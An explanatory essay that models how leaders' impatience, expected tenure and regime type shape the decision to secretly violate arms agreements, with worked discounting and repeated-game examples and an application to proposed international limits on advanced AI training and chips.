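# How leaders' time horizons and regime type affect the decision to violate arms agreements

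## What it means to violate an arms agreement, and who decides

An arms agreement is a commitment between governments to limit or give up certain weapons, or the activities that lead to them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is probably the best known. No higher authority can force governments to keep such commitments, so they do so mostly because they expect to lose by cheating. The other parties may impose sanctions, retaliate or drop their own restraint. The gains from cheating may come early, but the losses tend to come late, since a secret programme can take years to discover and the response takes longer still. The people who decide whether to cheat hold office for a limited time. How long they expect to stay, and what happens to them afterwards, differs a great deal between a president who faces an election and a dictator who fears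 a coup. Political scientists have long studied whether such differences affect how states treat their agreements. The question now also matters for proposals to restrict the most advanced artificial intelligence by treaty, because a government that cheated might quickly gain a very large advantage.

### Violation, withdrawal and the cases in between

A government violates an arms agreement when it breaks the terms while still claiming to honour them. Most arms treaties also have an exit clause, and a government that uses it to withdraw breaks no rule. The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required. The other parties know about a withdrawal and can start responding at once, whereas a violator hopes that they will keep restraining themselves while the violation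 stays secret.

Some conduct is neither clearly compliant nor clearly a violation. A government may exploit vague wording to do something that the drafters would have opposed but did not clearly forbid. This is a problem for AI, where the technology changes faster than any treaty text. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent methods outside the definition and advance quickly with those. They therefore define AI very broadly, and concede that the definition is too broad because it might cover a spellchecker. Under the draft, the parties would also presume that any unauthorised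 AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose.

Subordinates may also break the rules without orders. In 2004 South Korea told international inspectors that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium four years earlier without the government's knowledge. A leader who did not decide on a violation may still have to answer for it. The first article of the MIRI draft requires each party to prevent forbidden development anywhere in its jurisdiction, so a government could not excuse itself by blaming a company or a laboratory. But an explanation of the violation would still need to establish whether the government ordered the work or failed to stop it.

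Inspectors may also never find the forbidden activity because the government will not let them look. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the other parties can presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that drafters can make the refusal itself a procedural violation.

### The choice with time left out

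Suppose first that everything happens at once. Four quantities then describe the choice:

- *C*, the value of continued compliance: what the government gets from an agreement that everyone keeps.
- *G*, the extra gain from a violation that nobody detects.
- *p*, the chance that the other parties detect it.
- *L*, the penalty they then impose.

A government that complies gets *C*. One that cheats and stays hidden gets *C* + *G*, because the others are still restraining themselves. One that cheats and fails to hide it loses the agreement and pays the penalty, so it ends up with −*L*. Violation has the higher expected value when

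(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × (*C* + *L*).

The break-even chance of detection is therefore *G* / (*G* + *C* + *L*). With a gain of 10, a compliance value of 5 and a penalty of 15, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in three. If the gain rises to 100, as it might if cheating could secure a decisive technological lead, cheating is worthwhile at any chance of detection below 83%. This is the main reason to think that an AI agreement would be harder to keep than most. Inspections that would deter a leader with less to gain might not deter one who expects a decisive lead.

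In the formula, the agreement's own benefits also help deter violations, since a violator who is caught loses *C* as well as incurring *L*. But *C* depends on trust, and a leader who suspects that rivals are already cheating will put it near zero or below. Scher and colleagues foresee this situation, in which leaders may come to weigh the risk that a hidden project elsewhere succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

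This argument relies heavily on the assumption that a detected violator keeps nothing from the violation. That holds only if the other parties detect the violation within the response window, the time in which they can still act before a secret advance becomes decisive. If they detect it later, the violator may face no penalty at all.

### States last, leaders do not

Much of the theory of international cooperation treats the state as the one that gains and loses, and as a single actor that lasts more or less forever. This simplification helps explain why rivals cooperate at all. Two states that expect to deal with each other for generations have a lot to lose by cheating today, an effect game theorists call the shadow of the future.

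Individual leaders decide whether to violate an agreement, whether they are a president, a party secretary or a handful of generals. Suppose that in 2027 a leader approves a covert programme, meaning prohibited weapons or AI work that the government hides from the other parties. Foreign intelligence services find it in 2032, and the country is under sanctions from 2033 to 2043. If the leader left office in 2031, he or she bears none of the sanctions as leader, and feels them afterwards only to the extent that he or she cares about the country, the party or a reputation. So a violation that looks foolish with the state's *L* in the formula may not look foolish with the leader's.

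Delay can work the other way too. If the programme needs eight years to produce anything, the leader who ran the risk hands the prize to a successor. A short time horizon, that is, a short reach into the future over which outcomes still carry real weight in a leader's decision, therefore encourages violations that pay quickly and discourages slow ones. (How steeply leaders mark down later outcomes, their discount rate, needs separate treatment.)

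The mismatch is especially wide for AI, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. A thirty-year halt would outlast three consecutive two-term US presidents, and any of their successors could decide to cheat on it.

How long leaders last, and who can remove them, depends heavily on the kind of regime. In a democracy, voters choose the government in elections that the incumbent can lose, and the loser leaves. Everything else is an autocracy, and a common classification, which the political scientist Barbara Geddes introduced in 1999, sorts autocracies by who actually holds power:

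- In a party-based regime, such as Vietnam or the Soviet Union after Stalin, a ruling party controls careers and policy and can usually manage, and sometimes remove, its leader.
- In a military regime, such as Argentina between 1976 and 1983, a group of senior officers governs and the leader needs their consent.
- In a personalist regime, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, one leader dominates, and no party, army or elite can reliably restrain or remove him.

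Many datasets add a category for ruling monarchies such as Saudi Arabia's. Real governments mix these types and gradually shift between them. China has a strong ruling party, but its legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and specialists disagree about how far the party can still restrain Xi Jinping. Any AI agreement between China and the United States in the near future would be between Xi, who has no fixed date for leaving office, and Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. The US Constitution bars Trump from winning a third election.

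### What an AI agreement would limit

The MIRI draft is among the most detailed and strictest proposals so far. It targets artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further development would produce such a system, so the draft would restrict the steps towards it.

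The first restriction is on training, the computation that creates a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower limit of 10^23. These limits are low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit for new runs, and it was already an ordinary near-frontier model in 2025.

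The second restriction, on hardware, would bar anyone from running a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 together in 2025. At their full rated speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, or four years at a more realistic half speed. A thousand H100s at half speed would need a little over three weeks. At 2025 prices they would cost roughly $30 million, which a government could easily afford. The agreement therefore depends on finding almost every chip, and Scher and colleagues would have the parties locate existing stocks and track new chips from the factory onwards.

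The proposed agreement would also restrict research, which its proponents admit is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a hidden cluster could do with one chip what once took 27, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. A state could undermine the agreement by hiding only a team of researchers with hardly any hardware.

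The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would respond to an offender first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the offender's work directly. Sanctions fall on a country even if its government has changed since the violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that decided to break out might need little time, because their plan lets AI chips go on existing, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They accept the shorter response window so that today's AI can stay in use.

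### How verification would look for a covert programme

Baker and colleagues organise verification around the ways a government could hide forbidden AI work. The government could lie about what a declared training run produced, or falsify the tests on a declared model. It could use a known data centre for undeclared work. It could also build a secret data centre or spread the work over many scattered chips.

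They propose six "layers" to counter these, each meant to give largely independent evidence. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could log their activity, taps on the cables between chips could record traffic to compare with the declared work, and sensors could measure power use so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage by national intelligence agencies.

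Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until there is substantial further research and engineering. Whistleblowing, interviews and espionage need much less preparation, but the first two work only if some of the people who know the secret are willing to talk or bad at lying. For now, *p* in the formula would depend largely on human loyalty, which differs between regimes.

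Verification built to Baker and colleagues' specification could also miss some violations of the MIRI limit. They set out to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, but a thousand chips running for three weeks would breach the limit.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has accepted AI limits of this kind. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) said so again when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July. Because leaders have had no such limits to keep or break, evidence on how they might behave has to come from older arms agreements.

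Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the results of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, including a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Under terms this vague, a government could fail to report an incident and nobody could easily show that it had broken a promise.

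Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the same article.

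The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if they did, the agreement would be hard to verify, because satellites can't photograph a human decision inside a chain of command as they can a data centre.

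The understanding also does not limit competition in AI development. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's report. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

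## What a leader's discount rate is made of

If sanctions for breaking an AI agreement today came only in 2035, Trump would have been out of office for six years, and Xi would be about 82 and might no longer be in power. Both would have reason to give those sanctions less weight than sanctions due next month, even if they are patient people.

Economists usually use a single number, the discount rate, to describe how much less someone values future payoffs than present ones. For leaders, it helps to split this number into parts, because different things affect each part. For example, more job security leads a leader who fears a coup to give more weight to the future, but has no effect on one who is simply impatient.

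### Impatience, tenure and life after office

Three quantities go into the rate:

- Impatience (δ) is how steeply a leader marks down an outcome just because it comes later, even when certain to be in office to see it. With δ at 5%, an outcome loses about 5% of its weight with each year of delay.
- The exit hazard (h) is the yearly chance that the leader loses office or dies in it. If h never changes, the chance of still being in office after *t* years is e^(−ht), and the average remaining tenure is 1/h. A leader with h at 20% can expect five more years on average and has a 30% chance of lasting six.
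- The weight on life after office (φ) is how much the leader cares about outcomes that come after leaving, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as if still in office). Concern for the country or for a place in history can raise it.

The weight on an outcome *t* years away is then

e^(−δt) × [e^(−ht) + φ(1 − e^(−ht))].

The term e^(−δt) discounts the outcome for delay alone. The square bracket averages the full weight the leader gives the outcome if still in office, which has probability e^(−ht), and the lower weight φ the leader gives it after leaving office, which has probability 1 − e^(−ht).

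If φ is 0, the bracket equals e^(−ht) and the whole expression becomes e^(−(δ + h)t). A leader who cares nothing about life after office therefore behaves like one who will never leave but has an impatience of δ + h. Their choices alone would not distinguish a secure but impulsive dictator from a patient prime minister who is about to fall. If φ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and tenure has no effect, so even a leader who expects to lose office next month plans as if staying forever.

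For a leader with δ at 5% and h at 20%, an outcome keeps these shares of its full weight:

| Years until the outcome | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 76% | 90% |
| 6 | 22% | 48% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 19% | 37% |

In the middle column, where φ is 0.5, the leader's discount rate starts at 15% a year, drops to about 7% by year 10, and keeps falling towards 5%. It falls because the leader has probably left office by then, and further delay makes that only slightly more likely. A leader can therefore discount the next few years more steeply than the distant future without any quirk of psychology.

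The formula doesn't capture fixed terms, under which a president's exit hazard is low until the last day and then 100%. It also omits a feature of re-election models, in which h can depend on what the leader does, including whether he or she cheats. A single φ may also be too simple, since a retired leader could enjoy the credit for a secret success but care little about the sanctions.

The idea behind φ has some experimental support. Rips's *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* describes five studies in which participants discounted future benefits less when they felt more connected to their future selves. Participants also made choices for fictional characters who were about to go through a life-changing event, and preferred benefits before the event and costs after it. Losing office is presumably such an event, and a violation with early benefits and late costs fits the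 same preference. However, choosing for a fictional character is very different from deciding whether to break a treaty.

### Why attitude to risk is something else

Impatience is easy to confuse with dislike of risk because later outcomes are usually less certain. A discount rate measures how much less a leader values an outcome because it arrives later. A leader who dislikes risk prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average value, even if both would be settled tomorrow.

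A risk-neutral leader treats a certain penalty of 130 and a 50% chance of a penalty of 260 as equal, a risk-averse leader fears the gamble more, and a risk-seeking leader prefers it. Two leaders with the same δ, h and φ can therefore disagree about whether to cheat. The exit hazard also involves chance, but it shortens a leader's time horizon whatever his or her attitude to risk, because e^(−ht) is the probability of still being in office at time t.

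The cases below assume a risk-neutral leader. Every figure is an expected value relative to compliance, so a penalty of 130 could represent a 50% chance of being caught and penalized 260.

### When impatience leads to cheating and when it prevents it

If two leaders care nothing about life after office, job security alone could explain why the patient one has a combined rate (δ + h) of 5% and the impatient one has a rate of 25%. If both have an impatience (δ) of 2%, the patient leader can expect another 33 years in office and the impatient one a little over four.

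Suppose leaders consider two covert programmes. The fast one brings a gain of 100 at year 2 and a penalty of 130 at year 6. The slow one requires 20 now, risks a penalty of 40 at year 3, when building work might reveal it, and brings a gain of 100 at year 8.

| Programme | Leader | Value of the gain today | Value of the costs today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Patient (5%) | 90.5 | 96.3 | Complies |
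| Fast | Impatient (25%) | 60.7 | 29.0 | Violates |
| Slow | Patient (5%) | 67.0 | 54.4 | Violates |
| Slow | Impatient (25%) | 13.5 | 38.9 | Complies |

For example, the impatient leader values the fast programme's prize at 100 × e^(−0.25 × 2) = 60.7 and its penalty at 130 × e^(−0.25 × 6) = 29.0.

Impatience favours violation only when the gains come before the penalties. When the costs come first, a patient leader is more likely to violate. A leader would start the fast programme at a combined discount rate above about 6.6% and the slow one at a rate below about 8.4%, so a leader at 7.5% would start both.

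Many real programmes probably mix the two patterns, with spending at the start, a gain a few years later and a penalty later still. Suppose a leader spends 30 now, gains 100 at year 3 and suffers a penalty of 130 at year 10. At a combined discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth 86.1 today and the spending and penalty total 108.8, so the leader complies. At 20%, the gain is worth 54.9 and the total is 47.6, so the leader violates. At 40%, which implies fewer than three more years in office if most of the rate is exit hazard, the gain is worth 30.1 and the total is 32.4, so the leader complies again. The leader most likely to cheat may therefore be one who expects a moderately short time in office, since a leader who expects to fall within months has little reason to begin.

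Concern for life after office can also stop the fast programme, but only if it is strong. Suppose the impatient leader's 25% discount rate consists of 5% impatience and 20% exit hazard. If φ rose from 0 to 1, this leader would make the same calculation as the patient leader and comply. But at φ = 0.5 violation is still worth more than compliance (75.6 against 62.7), and the leader complies only once φ passes about 0.84.

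Laboratory evidence supports the point about the order of gains and costs. In *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, Kölle and Lauer (2018) studied a social dilemma, where each person does best by free-riding but everyone does better if all cooperate. Cooperation fell substantially when they delayed only its benefits and rose when they delayed only its costs. Keeping an arms agreement usually resembles the version with delayed benefits, because a government gives up a weapon now in return for a safer future.

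The laboratory counterpart to the exit hazard is the chance that a repeated game stops after any given round. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play against a computer that cooperated until the student cheated and then never cooperated again. The students knew this, so they didn't have to guess what their opponent would do. They cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue, as the formula predicts, but only 1–3% of them played exactly as a rational calculator would in every game. The formula may therefore be a better guide to which way a change in tenure pushes people than to what a particular leader will do.

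### Does the rate stay constant?

The sums above hold δ constant from one year to the next. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, noted that political scientists had mostly borrowed this assumption from economics and paid little attention to how people actually trade the present against the future. They list several ways in which people depart from it:

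- Discount rates decline with delay, so that people mark down the next month much more steeply than a month ten years away.
- Preferences reverse as the moment of choice approaches.
- People discount small payoffs more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses.
- Their choices depend on what they were expecting.
- They prefer sequences that get better to sequences that get worse.

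Some of these habits would make violation less likely than the formula implies. Suppose the impatient leader discounts gains at 25% but losses at only 10%. The fast programme's prize is still worth 60.7, but its penalty is now valued at 71.3, so the leader complies. A preference for improving sequences would also make a leader less inclined to choose a programme whose benefits come before its penalty. The size effect could make violating an AI agreement more likely, because a leader might hardly discount a prize as large as a decisive lead, even if it were a decade away.

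Preference reversals matter most for treaties. The usual way to model them is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a person discounts at a steady rate but also multiplies everything that is not immediate by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. Such a person has a present bias. Imagine a leader with a steady rate of 5% and β at 0.6, who will have a chance in three years' time to cheat for an instant gain of 60, at the price of a penalty of 90 a year later. From today's distance β applies to both, the penalty looks larger (85.6 against 60, with the common factors left out), and the leader sincerely promises to comply. Three years later the gain is immediate and only the penalty takes the extra markdown. It now weighs 51.4 and the leader cheats. A violation like this one needs no bad faith at the signing. (Whole governments can have a present bias too, which affects how a treaty should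 time its penalties.)

The declining discount rate of a leader with φ at 0.5 has no such effect. If still in office in 2030, that leader will make the choice they planned in 2027, provided that nothing else has changed.

Streich and Levy applied the quasi-hyperbolic model to the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod had used this game to argue that selfish players can keep cooperating if future rounds matter enough to them. Streich and Levy concluded that cooperation is harder than Axelrod suggested if people discount the immediate future heavily.

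Axelrod's scores illustrate why. Each player gets 3 in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let *d* be the weight of each round relative to the one before, and suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. A player who cheats once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. The player therefore does better by cooperating only if 3*d* is more than 2, which means *d* must be above about 0.67. With β at 0.6, the loss counts for only 1.8*d*, which is less than the gain of 2 for any *d* below 1.

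Harsher opponents can still enforce cooperation. An opponent playing grim trigger cheats forever after a single offence, so the offender loses 2 in every later round. A β of 0.6 then raises the required *d* only from 0.50 to about 0.63. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) reports the same contrast, using theory and simulations to show that present bias undermines forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat but makes no significant difference to punitive ones. Cooperation in general also remains possible, since *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends the classic proofs about what patient players can sustain in repeated games to people who discount in this way.

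Sanctions that end once the violator returns to compliance resemble tit-for-tat, and the permanent collapse of an agreement resembles grim trigger. If leaders have a present bias, temporary sanctions lose more of their deterrent effect than the threat of permanent collapse does. But that threat is harder to believe, because a collapse also hurts the governments that impose it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to decisions that play out over years. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of research on such choices, notes that people who show the anomalies do not generally regard them as mistakes, so a leader might not correct them on reflection. But the estimates it collects suggest that discount rates decline mostly over short delays. As *Exponential discounting anomalies* explains, the estimates vary with the length of delay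 across all the studies, but this relationship disappears when studies with horizons of a year or less are excluded.

The evidence for declining rates is disputed. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, argued that the same kind of experiment that rejects a constant rate can as easily reject hyperbolic discounting. He thinks people follow a simpler procedure based on similarity. If two dates seem similar, people ignore the difference between them and compare the amounts. On this account, a leader might treat sanctions in nine years and sanctions in ten as the same, but see a big difference between sanctions this year and next.

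A constant rate therefore looks like a reasonable approximation for outcomes more than a year away, as long as anything immediate gets extra weight. In the fast programme, neither the prize nor the penalty is immediate, so β shrinks both by the same proportion and neither leader changes course. In the slow programme, only the initial spending is immediate. With β at 0.6, the patient leader would value the later gain at 40.2 and the costs at 40.7, and would narrowly decide to comply, or perhaps to delay the programme another year.

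### How distance changes the thinking itself

In all these models, a distant outcome differs from a near one only in having less weight. The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport challenged this in 2012 in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons*. They drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly and about near ones in detail. When an event is far off, people mostly consider whether it is desirable, and as it approaches they begin to consider whether it is feasible and what it will involve.

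A leader may then find an arms agreement attractive while its obligations are years away, because the leader thinks of it mainly as peace or safety. It looks worse when inspectors are due next month and the leader pictures foreigners inside particular buildings, even though the leader's discount rate has not changed. The same habit could make a slow covert programme look better than it is, since a leader who thinks about a distant prize in the abstract may overlook the engineering problems and the many people who would have to keep the secret. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger, but the theory suggests that a leader's enthusiasm at a signing ceremony is weak evidence of later compliance.

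Dvir's (2021) doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, *Shifting Horizons*, examines how time horizons affect which options people consider. Dvir argues that people first screen out most possible policies and then choose from a short list, and that those with long time horizons keep a longer and more varied list. He tested this with a two-phase experiment that separated the screening from the choice. Time horizons affected the screening directly and, through it, the strategy people chose.

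If leaders decide in the same way, the formula applies only to options that survive the screening. A leader with a short horizon might never compare a slow covert programme with compliance, because nobody would propose the programme. Dvir recruited his participants on MTurk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, so it is unclear how well the result applies to cabinets and politburos, where staff draw up the list of options.

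Dvir also examined where time horizons come from, using a survey experiment and a statistical analysis of leaders in international conflicts between 1918 and 2015. He expected circumstances to lead people to depart from their natural inclinations. For instance, a crisis that the public cares about should shorten a politician's time horizon, while high immediate costs should make a quick response less tempting. Overall, he found that circumstances and personal traits together shape time horizons. He also predicted that risk-averse people would have shorter horizons because they want to end the uncertainty of a conflict quickly. If so, researchers have one more reason to measure risk aversion and patience separately.

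### Measuring patience in policy elites

Few researchers have managed to measure the patience of people who make foreign policy. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, recruited 92 American policy elites with an average age of 52, including former members of Congress, senior trade negotiators and business executives. The researchers approached people through personal contacts, and nearly a fifth took part. They also sent the same invitation to congressional staff who did not know their laboratory, but none responded.

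Each participant made 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days, and the number of times they chose to wait measured their patience. The elites were clearly more patient on average than 509 students at the University of California, San Diego, who did the same task. But Hafner-Burton emphasises in *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* that the elites also differed widely among themselves. A country's behaviour could therefore depend on which of them makes the decision.

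The task ranks people by patience, but it can't supply a value of δ for the formula. Many of the students agreed to wait only when the later sum passed $110. Someone who needs an extra 10% to wait 30 days discounts the future at more than 100% a year. Compounded over six years, that 30-day rate would reduce a penalty to about a thousandth of its full weight. The same students presumably give more weight than that to what happens after they graduate.

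The participants also considered a hypothetical trade agreement. Patient students wanted to invite more countries to the negotiations, even though this would make the bargaining more complicated. Hafner-Burton and colleagues expected patient people to be keener to join the finished agreement too, but found no appreciable effect among students or elites. They suggest this may be because they did not tell participants that all of the agreement's benefits would come late. Strategic reasoning had a larger effect than patience. The students who thought furthest ahead about other players' moves were about 11 percentage points more likely to join, roughly twice the effect of adding an enforcement mechanism.

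A later experiment deals more directly with violation. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, asked 95 American policy elites how likely they would be to sign a trade agreement, then asked again after telling them there was a 50% chance that the United States would fail to meet its obligations. The number who put their chance of signing above 60% fell from 61 to 36, and the average willingness to sign fell by about 15 percentage points.

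The researchers had randomly told some participants that an independent mechanism would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, and told the rest that no such mechanism existed. This made almost no difference to how far willingness to sign fell. Patience mattered more, with willingness falling by about 11 points more among the most patient participants than among the least patient. The researchers measured risk aversion separately, using choices between lotteries, and found a similar effect of about 12 points. Patience still mattered after they controlled for risk aversion, which suggests that patient participants were worried about slow consequences, such as a damaged reputation or eventual retaliation. The evidence on patience is only a correlation, though, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be patient.

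If the pattern holds for arms agreements, impatient leaders are more willing than patient ones to sign commitments that their governments may not keep. More of a treaty's members would then be likely to violate it than one would expect from the list of signatories, and prompt formal penalties would do little to deter them from joining.

The experiment's findings may not apply to arms violations. It was about trade, where a broken promise costs money and seldom threatens anybody's survival. It also concerned the decision to join an agreement that the country might later fail to honour, which is different from the decision to cheat in secret. Patient leaders can also misjudge the odds. Hafner-Burton notes in her later article that experienced elites are prone to overconfidence, and a patient leader who is wrongly sure that inspectors will find nothing may still cheat.

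The samples also contained no autocrats, so we can't tell from them whether dictators are more or less patient than elected politicians. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly inferred patience from features of the state, such as how long a regime was likely to last. This method comes closer to measuring h than δ, but there is little other evidence for leaders like Saddam Hussein or Xi.

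## Time in office and the incentive to keep agreements

A leader's expected remaining tenure is the average number of years he or she can still expect to hold office. If the exit hazard, h, is constant, this equals 1/h. People often use how long the leader has already served or how long the law allows him or her to stay instead, which are easier to look up, but either can be badly misleading.

Someone who judges new dictators by the famous long-serving ones will greatly overestimate how long new ones last, because we mostly notice the survivors. Suppose that half of all new dictators are insecure, with an exit hazard of 40% a year, and half are secure, with a hazard of 5%. Half of the group will be gone within a little over four years. After ten years, about 97% of those still in power will be secure.

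Time in office may also make the same leader safer. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita model a leader who takes power with whatever supporters are available and gradually learns which to trust. Each year the leader identifies and replaces some of the untrustworthy ones. If half of the supporters are untrustworthy at first and the leader spots a fifth of those remaining each year, a supporter's chance of being dropped starts at 10% and falls to about 2% after ten years. Those who remain expect to keep their privileges for a long time, so they have more reason to protect the leader. In this model, h falls with years in office, setting aside old age and illness.

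Legal terms can understate or overstate how long a leader will stay in office. The vast majority of sub-Saharan African countries limit elected presidents to two terms, but some presidents obey the limit and others try to manipulate it, as Carbone and Cassani (2023) note. A president who expects to abolish the limit does not expect the current term to be the last. A prime minister with no term limit could soon lose office in a confidence vote.

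### When future cooperation outweighs one round of cheating

The standard model for why tenure should matter is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *d* again be the weight of each round relative to the one before. Against a partner who answers any cheating by never cooperating again, cooperation is worthwhile if

gain from cheating once ≤ *d* / (1 − *d*) × loss in each later round.

With Axelrod's scores, the gain and the loss are both 2, so *d* must be at least 0.5. A leader who cares only about his or her time in office also multiplies *d* by the chance of still being in office next round. If that chance is 70%, *d* must be at least 0.71. A shorter expected tenure therefore makes cheating more tempting, provided the gain comes at once and the punishment later.

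In reality a "round" lasts as long as the other side needs to notice and respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, includes this delay explicitly. In his model, a party keeps an agreement if

*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where *r* is its discount rate and Δ is the time before the other party can detect and answer a violation. The other terms are yearly amounts: *a* is what a party gets while cheating unnoticed, *z* is what it gets while both comply, and *c* is what it loses when both cheat. The condition has to hold for both parties.

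Suppose that *a* is 2, *z* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. A leader with a combined discount rate of 5% would comply as long as the other parties could detect and respond to cheating within about 14 years. For a leader with a rate of 25%, the limit would be 2.8 years. If *a* rises to 10, as it might with advanced AI, the limit falls to 2.9 years for the first leader and seven months for the second. Inspectors who need a year to find a hidden data centre would then deter the first leader but not the second.

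The players in Fearon's model are states, and *r* is the state's discount rate. Replacing it with a leader's own rate assumes that the leader decides alone and cares nothing about what happens after leaving office.

### Long-lived countries with short-lived leaders

Conconi and Sahuguet, in *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, separate a country's time horizon from its leader's. In their model, two countries last forever and play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the leaders who choose the moves serve limited terms that begin and end at different times in each country. They show that full cooperation is possible only if leaders can win re-election.

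Suppose the leaders of two states each serve a single two-year term and care only about those two years. Their terms are staggered, so one of them is always in a final year. A leader in a final year has no later cooperation to protect, so he or she cheats regardless of what anyone has promised. If the partner responds to any cheating by ending cooperation permanently, the agreement collapses the first time a leader reaches a final year. Everyone can foresee this, so the leaders have no reason to comply before then either.

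A weaker kind of cooperation could survive if new leaders tolerated cheating by departing ones. Each leader would get 0 in the first year and 5 in the second, more than the total of 2 they would get if everyone always cheated. But one side or the other would always be violating the agreement, so it would hardly count as an arms agreement.

By the same logic, agreements are even harder to sustain when both sides know the date of the last round and no new leaders follow. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, state the standard result that players then cheat in every round, however many there are. They will cheat in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. Fearon gives this result little practical weight because it breaks down after small changes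 to the model, such as making the players unsure when the last round will be. That uncertainty is realistic for a prime minister who might lose office at any time, but less so for an American president in a second term, which ends on a known date.

A ruling party may also restrain a departing leader. *Working and Shirking* describes groups that continue indefinitely as their members change, so they include both newcomers with long careers ahead and veterans with short horizons. A ruling party is such a group. Its younger members would have to live with the sanctions for a violation, so they might refuse to help a president who will be gone by then.

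Renewable terms remove the fixed end to a leader's time in office. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) find that cooperation can also be easier to sustain between leaders who have to win re-election than between leaders who stay for ever, even though the latter have a longer future. A leader who has to win re-election can lose office as well as the partner's cooperation by cheating.

We can use Axelrod's scores to calculate how patient a leader must be to keep an agreement. The leaders in this table care only about their own time in office, and any cheating ends cooperation for good.

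| Chance of staying in office each round | Value of office itself | Lowest *d* at which the leader complies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% whatever the leader does | Any | 0.50 |
| 70% whatever the leader does | Any | 0.71 |
| 70% after complying, 30% after cheating | 0 | 0.61 |
| 70% after complying, 30% after cheating | 2 a round | 0.48 |
| 0% (last round) | Any | Never complies |

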